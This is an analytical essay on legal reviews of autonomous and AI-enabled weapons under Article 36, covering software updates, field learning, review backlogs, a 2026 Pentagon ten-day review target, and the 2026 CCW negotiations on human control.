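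Lifecycle review also catches problems that arise without any update. When the enemy disguised its tanks, the weapon's performance changed although its software hadn't. Under Buchan's approach, this doesn't trigger a new review under Article 36. The commander's duties to take precautions still apply, but a commander who sees a few failures may not realise that other units have seen them too. A monitoring team that collects reports from all the units could notice the pattern sooner.

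In practice, the two sides are closer than they sound. An internal rule of the Australian Department of Defence requires a legal review before a "new or materially modified" weapon enters service, so even Australia, the leading supporter of lifecycle review, has used a threshold for the formal step. It would be sensible to record and test every update, monitor the weapon in service, and reserve the full review for material changes. Article 36 may not require all of that, but without the records, tests and monitoring, a state would struggle to know when a full review was due.

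### Weapons that learn in the field

So far, engineers have retrained the software and then decided whether to send it out. A weapon could instead keep learning while troops use it. It would change without anyone sending an update, so there would be no obvious moment for a review.

To review all of a weapon's possible changes in advance, reviewers would have to predict what it might encounter, what it might learn from each encounter and whether it would then behave lawfully. This may be possible for a weapon that can adjust only one or two things, such as its aim in strong wind. For a weapon that can learn more freely on a battlefield, there are far too many combinations to test.

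Many lawyers favour repeated reviews after deployment. The objection is that these reviews may come too late to prevent the use of unlawful weapons, as Article 36 is supposed to do. If a drone learns something dangerous on Tuesday and reviewers examine it on Friday, it may already have fought for three days in a state that nobody had reviewed.

Repeated reviews can satisfy Article 36 if each one covers how the weapon behaves now and everything it could reasonably learn before the next review. The time allowed between reviews therefore depends on how quickly learning could increase the risk to civilians. Suppose reviewers find a false identification rate of 1% and won't accept more than 2%. If engineers can guarantee that learning raises the rate by no more than 0.1 percentage points a day, the next review must take place within ten days. Without such a guarantee, no interval is short enough,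 and the state shouldn't let the weapon learn in combat.

Some learning needs no further review. A weapon might learn to aim slightly ahead of a moving vehicle, which helps it hit the same target without adding to the danger for anyone else. But if it learned that it hit more tanks by attacking closer to houses, it would increase the risk to civilians. Engineers would have to block that kind of learning or stop the weapon until reviewers had examined it. William Boothby, a British specialist in weapons law, similarly accepts software that learns to detect civilians more reliably, but not software that can loosen the limits its designers took from the law.

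If 50 drones learn separately, they could become 50 slightly different weapons, each with its own errors. Reviewers would then have to examine every drone, perhaps near the front and without the engineers who understand it. Automatic reports of each drone's changes would help, but someone would still have to judge whether the reports were complete.

A simpler approach would be for the drones to only record what they see, and for engineers to combine the recordings, retrain one version, test it and send it to all 50. The drones would adapt more slowly, but reviewers would have one identifiable version to examine. Few missions seem likely to need learning so urgently that this delay would be worse than fielding 50 untested variants.

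### How a backlog builds up

Even ordinary updates can arrive faster than lawyers can review them. Army policy requires soldiers who substantially change a weapon's use or effects to get a new legal opinion from one national office, though the Army's top lawyer can appoint others for specific systems. The Lieber Institute article calls this centralised process a "single point of failure".

Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten units each update their weapons every two weeks. The office can handle five reviews at once, and each takes two weeks.

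requests per week = units ÷ weeks between updates = 10 ÷ 2 = 5

reviews completed per week = reviews handled at once ÷ weeks per review = 5 ÷ 2 = 2.5

If the office is already full at the start, the queue grows by 2.5 requests a week and reaches 30 after 12 weeks. A request that arrives then will wait 12 weeks for its turn, and the review will take another two. By the time the unit gets its answer, it will have produced seven newer versions.

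Units could withdraw old requests whenever they had a newer version. That would keep the queue short, but the office could still review each unit's software only once every four weeks, so half of the updates would never get a review. The short queue might mislead people into thinking the office was keeping up.

| Change to the example | Requests per week | Reviews the office can complete per week | Result |
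|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 2.5 | Backlog grows by 2.5 a week |
| Each review takes ten calendar days | 5 | 3.5 | Backlog grows by 1.5 a week |
| The office handles ten reviews at once | 5 | 5 | No spare capacity, so a busy week causes lasting delays |
| Only one update in five needs a full review | 1 | 2.5 | The office keeps up |
| All ten units share each update | 0.5 | 2.5 | The office keeps up easily |

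Screening out minor updates and sharing software help more than making the lawyers work faster. But the fourth row assumes that someone can tell which one in five updates is material. If that person misses one, an unreviewed material change will reach the front even though the office is keeping up with its reviews.

### How fast Ukraine's cycle would have to be

The Lieber Institute article points to Ukraine, where one side's innovation quickly prompts another from its opponent. Both Ukraine and Russia have joined Additional Protocol I, so Article 36 binds them. The article says AI weapons may sometimes need updates within hours, but it doesn't give a typical interval for the Ukrainian cycle, so the invented office can serve only as a point of comparison. With ten units, that office could keep up with at most one update per unit every four weeks.

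Even without a queue, an update can become useless while lawyers are reviewing it. Suppose engineers retrain the software in one day and the review begins immediately afterwards. The approved version then works until the enemy changes its disguise again.

share of time with an effective version = (days between enemy changes − 1 − review days) ÷ days between enemy changes

| Enemy changes its disguise | 14-day review | Ten-day review | Two-day review |
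|---|---|---|---|
| Every two weeks | 0% | 21% | 79% |
| Every four weeks | 46% | 61% | 89% |
| Every 12 weeks | 82% | 87% | 96% |

A two-week review puts the troops at fairly little disadvantage if the enemy adapts every 12 weeks. If the enemy adapts every two weeks, the same review leaves them with software that is always out of date, and commanders will be under strong pressure to skip it. These figures don't include testing, which could take longer than the legal review.

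Military need doesn't make an unreviewed weapon lawful, though, and the troops may have other options. Until the review is finished, they could use the new version only to suggest targets, with a person approving each strike. A person would probably recognise a lorry full of tyres on the video feed. This requires a working link, so a unit facing heavy jamming might have to keep the old version and accept that it will miss some tanks.

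### Bringing the review closer to the troops

The Lieber Institute article proposes that lawyers in military units carry out preliminary reviews and that more senior lawyers give final approval as a weapon matures. In peacetime, a brigade's lawyer could draft a review while the troops experiment, and the national office could complete it after the Army buys the weapon. During combat operations, lower levels could have more authority to approve changes.

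With ten units in the example, each lawyer would get one update every two weeks, which seems manageable. The law probably also allows it. Most of the experts behind the Tallinn Manual thought advice from a legal adviser at the relevant level of command could replace a formal review of a cyber weapon. But the gap in technical knowledge that worries Buchan would remain. A lawyer may know that an attack on a civilian lorry is illegal but have no way of finding out that retraining has made one more likely.

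A unit lawyer works beside the commander who wants the update, which may make an independent review harder. The Lieber Institute's *State Submissions on the Legal Review of AWS and Possible Good Practices* lists independence among the main themes in states' comments on these reviews, along with modifications that require a new review. Two units might also reach opposite conclusions about the same update. Unit lawyers are therefore better suited to spotting problems and imposing temporary limits than to giving final approval.

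Giving this authority to a theatre headquarters, which runs operations across a whole region, looks more promising. In one version of the Lieber Institute proposal, national reviewers would examine the basic weapon, and the theatre's lawyers would review later modifications. A theatre headquarters could keep a few engineers and testers beside its lawyers, which ten units probably couldn't each do. It would also notice if several units wanted the same update. But it would still be part of the command fighting the war, so the national office should see its decisions and be able to overrule them.

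### Approving a range of changes in advance

National reviewers could save more time by deciding in advance which changes don't need to come back to them. For the weapon that attacks tanks, they might allow retraining on new pictures of tanks under four conditions:

- The list of targets, the confidence level and the controls for stopping the weapon stay the same.
- The error rate stays below a fixed limit for each type of civilian vehicle.
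- Testers add civilian objects that resemble the enemy's new disguise.
- Troops can return to the previous version at once.

Tuesday's tyre update would fail the second condition because of its 20% error rate for lorries carrying tyres. Without the third condition, testers might never discover that rate. If an existing test collection contains 5,000 ordinary cars and no lorries carrying tyres, the update could pass easily.

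Engineers can do some of these tests quickly by running both versions on the same recorded scenes. If the versions give different results on 120 of 10,000 scenes, a person who spends a minute on each can review them all in two hours. This comparison fits the troops' timetable much better than new test flights. But it can't show that the error rate for the new disguise is low if engineers have only 20 recordings of it, so some updates will still need flight tests or temporary limits.

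Advance approval is probably the best way to keep legal review fast in cases like this one, because lawyers do the slow work before the enemy acts. But it requires more of them at the start, because a vague permission for "routine retraining" would leave the tyre problem to whoever was on duty.

### Sharing and sorting reviews

Units and services can also share completed reviews. If ten units want identical software for identical weapons in similar terrain, one review could cover them all. It wouldn't necessarily cover an eleventh unit that installed the software on a drone with a poorer camera. Reviewers therefore have to specify the software version, equipment and conditions that a shared review covers.

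The Lieber Institute article suggests a review board that could set priorities and fast-track urgent cases, with AI helping to screen requests. This would help if the sorting used evidence about the weapon's behaviour. If it relied on the developer's description, the tyre update, labelled "minor retraining for tanks", would probably go to the back of the queue or straight to approval. A safer program would compare the two versions' test results and prioritise updates that produced new errors involving civilians. Lawyers should still examine a random sample of the supposedly minor updates, since the program can also make mistakes.

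### Reviewing again after an incident

Some errors will get past every check. The campaign group Article 36 (2016) and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic drew on other areas of regulation to suggest measures including automatic continuing review and a further review when new evidence of harm emerges.

If the weapon attacked a lorry carrying tyres, the strike should trigger a review even though nobody had requested an update. Near misses should too, such as an operator stopping an attack on a similar lorry. Troops also need an interim rule to follow during the review, because a second strike may come long before the reviewers finish, as the second Patriot shootdown did in 2003. With software, they can often return to the previous version within minutes, which is much easier than replacing a faulty shell.

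Incident reports work poorly for weapons that lose contact before they strike. If no video comes back, the unit may record a destroyed tank when the weapon has hit a lorry. Soldiers may also hesitate to report a near miss if reporting it means losing a weapon they rely on. Reviewers could compare the unit's records with satellite images and reports from local people, but this would take time. Reviewers can use incident reports to correct a weapon's approval after something has gone wrong, but that can't justify skipping the tests beforehand, because the first evidence of a fault might be a driver's death.

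### The ten-day target

A memorandum that Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 sets a deadline for legal reviews of weapons used against drones. According to the Pentagon's announcement, which The St. Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted, officials should "generally" complete required reviews within ten days of receiving the necessary information. Military services and agencies must share completed reviews. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, describes the memorandum as covering military bases, critical infrastructure and other sites in the United States. The deadline therefore doesn't apply to updates to weapons that attack tanks abroad.

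The announcement doesn't specify whether the ten days are working days or calendar days. Ten working days are two weeks, the same as in the backlog example, so that deadline wouldn't increase the invented office's output. To complete five reviews a week within ten calendar days each, the office would have to handle a little over seven at once instead of five.

The memorandum also bars the services from repeating a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. This rule is sensible if someone has tested for the risk, but the announcement applies it to safety reviews and doesn't define a material change for legal ones. If a counter-drone gun's software is retrained while its barrel, ammunition and purpose stay the same, officials might disagree about whether its "configuration" has changed.

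Hegseth issued a corrected version dated 5 November. It changed the route for completed legal reviews and, according to Vincent, deleted a line about coordinating a "fielding review" with the help of a deputy general counsel. The deletion may simply follow from removing that official's role, and the Pentagon didn't immediately explain it. Vincent doesn't list the ten-day target among the changes, so it presumably still stands.

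Ten days should be enough for many updates. Suppose a gun that defends a base gets software to recognise one more model of drone. A lawyer who receives good test results then only has to check that the ammunition and area of use haven't changed, that the software doesn't confuse the drone with a small crewed aircraft, and that existing limits on where bullets and debris may fall still apply. An experienced lawyer could do this in a day or two and spend the rest of the time questioning the testers.

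Ten days is too short to produce missing evidence, since testers could need 60 days of trials to support a claimed error rate below 0.1%. The ten days start only after the information arrives, so an office could meet every deadline while troops waited months for the tests. Civilians would face more danger if an official in a hurry declared a thin file complete. The lawyer would then have ten days to examine test results that don't cover small crewed aircraft.

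The memorandum adds to the pressure to approve requests. ExecutiveGov reports that officials who reject a request must sign an explanation and send it to the counter-drone task force. If an approval authority doesn't respond within 30 days, the requester must notify the secretary's office. Written reasons are useful, and some delays probably come from officials avoiding decisions. But officials should also have to explain approvals and state which software version they approved and which tests they relied on. The lawyer should also be able to return an incomplete file without starting the ten-day clock.

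## Writing international rules on human control and legal review

The ten-day target applies only to American reviewers, and most other states aren't known to review their weapons. Governments are trying to agree on common rules in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The 1980 treaty has separate protocols on weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Italy's mission to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) counts 128 parties, and they include the United States, Russia, China and Israel. A protocol on autonomous weapons could bind the United States and Israel, which have not joined Additional Protocol I, but only if they accepted it.

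### Decision by consensus

States have discussed autonomous weapons in this forum for more than a decade. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* describes earlier rounds, in which proposals ranged from a binding treaty to no new legal measures. In 2023, states asked their expert group to write a "set of elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told a United Nations preparatory meeting that the work took 30 days of formal meetings over three years.

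The group decides by consensus, so a text passes only if no state objects. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* says this effectively gives every state a veto. The rule favours governments content with no agreement, because they can demand changes from those that badly want one. But if a text passes, the states with the most weapons have at least not objected to it.

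### From the December draft to the September text

The group adopted its final report on the night of 4 September 2026. The table compares it with the December 2025 rolling text of the GGE on LAWS. The September column is based on accounts by Human Rights Watch, the chair, the Turkish delegation and *The Washington Post*.

| Matter | December 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement and control | Needed for compliance with international law, especially the law of armed conflict | Still required, but only for compliance with the law of armed conflict |
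| Checking targets identified by AI | States should ensure "assessment of legal obligations by a human" | No requirement for a person to review such targets before an attack |
| Legal reviews | States "should" conduct them | States "must" conduct them, according to their own obligations |
| Review of modifications | Needed for changes with a "significant impact" on targeting functions or expected effects | No reported deletion, and the chair's last draft called such changes "material" |

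The first row leaves out a dispute over the word "human". Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, reports that the American delegation refused the term "human control" in March and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". Many delegations thought this too weak. Human Rights Watch (2026) later asked the group to attach "human" to both judgement and control. The chair and the Turkish delegate have since spoken of "control and human judgement", which may be a compromise. Because "human" comes after "control" in that phrase, a state could argue that software that stops a weapon at the edge of its area counts as control.

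The December draft did not plainly require a person to check each target. The closest clause called for a human to assess legal obligations, particularly the effects of identifying, selecting and engaging targets. If this is the safeguard whose removal the *Post* reported, it was already weak, because a commander could have made that assessment just once, when the weapon was activated.

The wording on legal reviews became firmer. In March, Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026) had urged the group to turn the recommendations in this part of the draft into legal obligations. In a United Nations recording made shortly before the adoption, the Turkish delegate listed the paragraph on legal reviews among those that used "must", but added that each state would conduct reviews according to its own obligations. On this reading, "must" adds little for Turkey or other states that are not party to Additional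 Protocol I.

The chair chose "material" because he thought words such as "substantially" were unhelpfully ambiguous, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the 3 September session. "Material" isn't obviously clearer. The December clause, which tied the review to targeting functions and expected effects, would be more help to a lawyer reviewing the software retrained to recognise tanks covered in tyres, because the retraining clearly changed how the weapon identified targets.

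The group also settled part of the definition. According to the chair, it depends on what a system can do, not on what its designers intended. A drone with an autonomous mode would therefore count even if its makers expected an operator to choose every target. Under the US directive, by contrast, the military's intended use decides whether such a drone needs senior review. The chair also distinguished between attacking a particular formation that the attackers have identified and letting the weapon choose a target within a category. The loitering weapon that searches farmland for any howitzer does the latter, so it would fall under the definition.

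### What the last session removed

IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* summarises the *Post*'s report that, on the final day, American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text with the cameras off and civil-society observers out of the room. They removed the requirement for weapons to operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner, and the provisions on ethical considerations and human review of targets. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) adds that the text also lost its references to explainability, traceability, design and development.

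The *Post* based its account on documents and three people familiar with the talks. Neither government responded to its questions. Austria's public statement to the preparatory meeting supports the account. Its delegate said that a few delegations had brought many last-minute changes, some of them fundamental.

Some safeguards had a shorter or more complicated history than the *Post*'s report suggests. The December draft didn't mention predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, but the July version, which the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) discusses, did. By July, the group had also dropped a December clause that restricted autonomous weapons to "military objects". The chair cut a paragraph against making, acquiring or transferring weapons that nobody could use lawfully, because some delegations had rejected "shall" as treaty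 language and he feared that "should" would weaken existing duties.

For weapons reviewers, the most serious losses from the text are predictability and reliability, because tests can measure them. According to the chair, the final text still requires that a weapon's use and expected effects "can be understood". His previous draft aimed to ensure that people did understand them, but he decided this was hard to guarantee. An accurate manual might satisfy the new wording even if no operator has read it.

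The day before the adoption, Switzerland warned that further deletions could jeopardize the whole package, and Brazil called further dilution untenable, but both joined the consensus. On the last day, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that agreement was uncertain. Two diplomats told Le Poidevin that the United States had formally approached at least six countries to win support for its position on the draft. One of them took this as a sign that the United States wanted a deal, which is plausible, since it could have blocked the report with a single objection.

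### The vote and the November conference

Support for negotiations grew during the year. According to Varella, the number of states ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft rose from just over 40 to more than 70 in one week in March. Human Rights Watch counted 76 by September. Of these, 70 were parties to the convention, about 55% of its members, which would have been enough to start negotiations in a forum that voted by majority.

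The UN General Assembly votes by majority, though its resolutions on such matters don't bind states. In a 2025 resolution, it asked the expert group to finish the elements "with a view to future negotiation" (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). In October 2026, in a vote the ICRC cited after the Review Conference, 163 states in the First Committee, the Assembly's disarmament committee, backed a resolution that called for negotiating an instrument. That is more than twice the number that had supported negotiations in Geneva, but a state can vote for "an instrument" without committing itself to a binding one.

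The Review Conference met from 16 November until early on 21 November. Beforehand, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol prohibiting some autonomous weapons and regulating others. NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) reports that seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed starting negotiations on a binding agreement.

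The states agreed to "develop" an instrument after some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", according to the conference's Swiss president (Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). The same report names the United States and Russia as opponents of binding rules. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that the expert group will spend another two years developing the instrument and recommending what legal form it should take.

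The mandate leaves open whether the instrument will be a binding protocol, and which weapons it will prohibit or only regulate. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters that the path to a binding instrument was "still open", A News reported. She called the outcome a significant achievement, although the UN Secretary-General had wanted a treaty by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". The mandate is some progress, since developing an instrument goes further than listing its elements. But the consensus rule hasn't changed, and the states that opposed binding rules in November can do so again in 2028.

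### Would the proposals help with speed?

A treaty would help reviewers only if it addressed the situations in which they run out of time. The table compares five proposals at each of the three speeds.

| Proposal | Speed it addresses | What others could check |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on unpredictable systems | Seconds per engagement, updates per month | Test records, if the state shares them |
| Ban on targeting people | Seconds per engagement | Target lists and evidence from strikes |
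| Limits on time and area | Seconds per engagement | Mission logs |
| Duty to review weapons and modifications | Updates per month | Yearly counts of reviews and software versions |
| Shared review practice | Updates per month, indirectly | Published procedures |

**Unpredictable systems.** The December draft prohibited autonomous weapons if users could not anticipate and limit their effects in an attack as the law requires. This covers engagements that are too fast for a person to supervise, because the commander then depends entirely on knowing in advance what the weapon will do. It also covers software updates, which can make an old weapon unpredictable again. But the clause has no numerical threshold. Gathering evidence for a very low failure rate can take months, so a weapon updated every two weeks would always be running software that lacked such evidence. Other states could check compliance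 only if they saw the test results, which governments normally keep secret.

The ICRC wants to ban weapons that a person's presence, proximity or contact can trigger, and those whose target profile represents people. The 1997 treaty defines an anti-personnel mine in almost the same words. The ban would remove some of the judgements that are hardest to make in seconds, such as whether a soldier is surrendering. The ICRC also fears that police forces would acquire these weapons. Opponents could reply that a total ban would include an automatic gun defending a remote base against attackers on foot, even though it may endanger few civilians.

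This ban is the easiest to state clearly, but it is harder to check than the ban on mines. Inspectors can count mines in a warehouse, whereas a drone that hunts tanks might be able to hunt people after a change to its target list. Investigators could look for strikes on people with no vehicle nearby, but a drone under a pilot's control can leave the same wreckage. They would need the weapon's records to tell the difference, but the final text no longer mentions traceability.

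Under the December draft, states should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. These limits reduce how much can go wrong before someone looks again, though they don't give anyone longer to check a strike. They are also easy to record, because a weapon can log its position, the time and each shot. But without a maximum, they would be as loose as the limits in the US directive. A ten-minute cap on unsupervised searching would be much easier to enforce. It would allow the Ukrainian module that guides a drone for its last 20 seconds, but not an hour-long hunt by Russia's V2U. States would probably demand exceptions for ship defences, which may have to stay in automatic mode for longer.

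A rule requiring legal review of weapons and their modifications would directly cover software updates, and it could bind states that have no such duty under Additional Protocol I. The main difficulty is compliance, since most parties to that Protocol aren't known to carry out the reviews it already requires. A new protocol could require each state to report every year how many autonomous weapons it fielded, how many software versions it issued and how many of each it reviewed. These numbers would reveal little to an enemy. If a state reported 26 versions and one review, others could ask who had decided that the remaining 25 changes were minor, though they still couldn't tell whether the one review was any good.

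The December draft encouraged states to exchange review practices voluntarily. This wouldn't make any single review faster, but it could give a small state a tested checklist to start from. Turkey insisted that nothing in the final report should require states to share source code or training data, so the exchange would probably cover methods rather than evidence. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, a UN research institute ran four workshops during the September session, where delegates applied the law to realistic scenarios. Without needing a treaty, states could start doing the same next month with an invented software update, comparing whether each would require a new review.

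None of the five proposals addresses the number of targets per day. Software such as Maven or Lavender only proposes targets, so it falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon. Restoring the safeguard on reviewing AI-identified targets might not cover such software either, because the safeguard belonged to a text about autonomous weapons. The safeguard would also need to specify what a review involves, or checks as brief as those reported for Lavender might satisfy it.

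Separate UN talks do cover this software. Arms Control Today's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* reports that many participants worried that faster decisions would leave less time for informed human judgement. A useful rule for these systems would apply to the headquarters rather than the weapon. It could, for example, require the headquarters to record how long people spent on each target and how many targets they rejected. Investigators could check those records after a wrongful strike, and the headquarters could use them before then.

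### Whether existing law is enough

Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. It said states should choose their own forms of human control and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war. A 2025 UN General Assembly resolution partly supports the last point, recognising that new technologies could help protect civilians in certain circumstances. The United States also argues that existing law suffices, and Le Poidevin lists India and Turkey among the states with this view. Russia and the United States prefer national guidelines to binding international rules, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *States Reach Agreement at Autonomous Weapons Talks in Geneva*.

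Much of this is right. Nobody in Geneva disputes that the law of armed conflict applies, and deliberately bombing a bus full of civilians is illegal whether a pilot or a program guides the bomb. Vague new terms could also do damage. If a treaty required "human control" without defining it, governments might argue for years about what it meant, and some would claim that anything the treaty didn't mention was allowed.

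Pakistan replied in March that a safeguard should be judged by whether it meets present needs, not by whether its wording already appears in the law. The ICRC wanted the text to explain how existing rules apply to these weapons and to add specific measures. Others see a gap in accountability. In den Bosch told Reuters that the law binds states and individuals rather than machines, and that some governments therefore want new rules (ThePrint). Another delegation argued in a United Nations recording that human control is needed to determine who is responsible for a war crime.

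Austria's reply is more convincing. It warned that without common rules, each country will develop its own interpretation, which has already happened. National manuals differ on how certain an attacker must be, and lawyers disagree about whether a judgement made at activation can cover a strike two hours later. Existing law applies to both questions, but neither it nor the September text gives an agreed answer, so supporters of a treaty still have to show that they can agree on something more precise.

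International rules also have to keep up with the weapons. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* quotes a warning from former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz that the talks could become "increasingly disconnected from on-the-ground realities". He wrote this after China, Israel, Russia and the United States had refused to sign even a joint declaration at a summit on military AI in Spain. A weapon updated every two weeks will go through about 52 versions before the new mandate ends. By then, rules about particular sensors or software would be out of date, but a duty to test each version against civilian vehicles would still apply.

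If consensus fails in 2028, the states that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as supporters of the ban on anti-personnel mines did in the 1990s. They could agree on stronger rules because no opponent would have a veto. The United States, Russia and China never joined the mine ban, though, and they might stay out of this treaty too. The treaty would still bind its members' forces, and could forbid them to buy weapons that lacked a mission log or a way to call off an attack. Manufacturers that wanted to sell to those members would then have a reason to include both.
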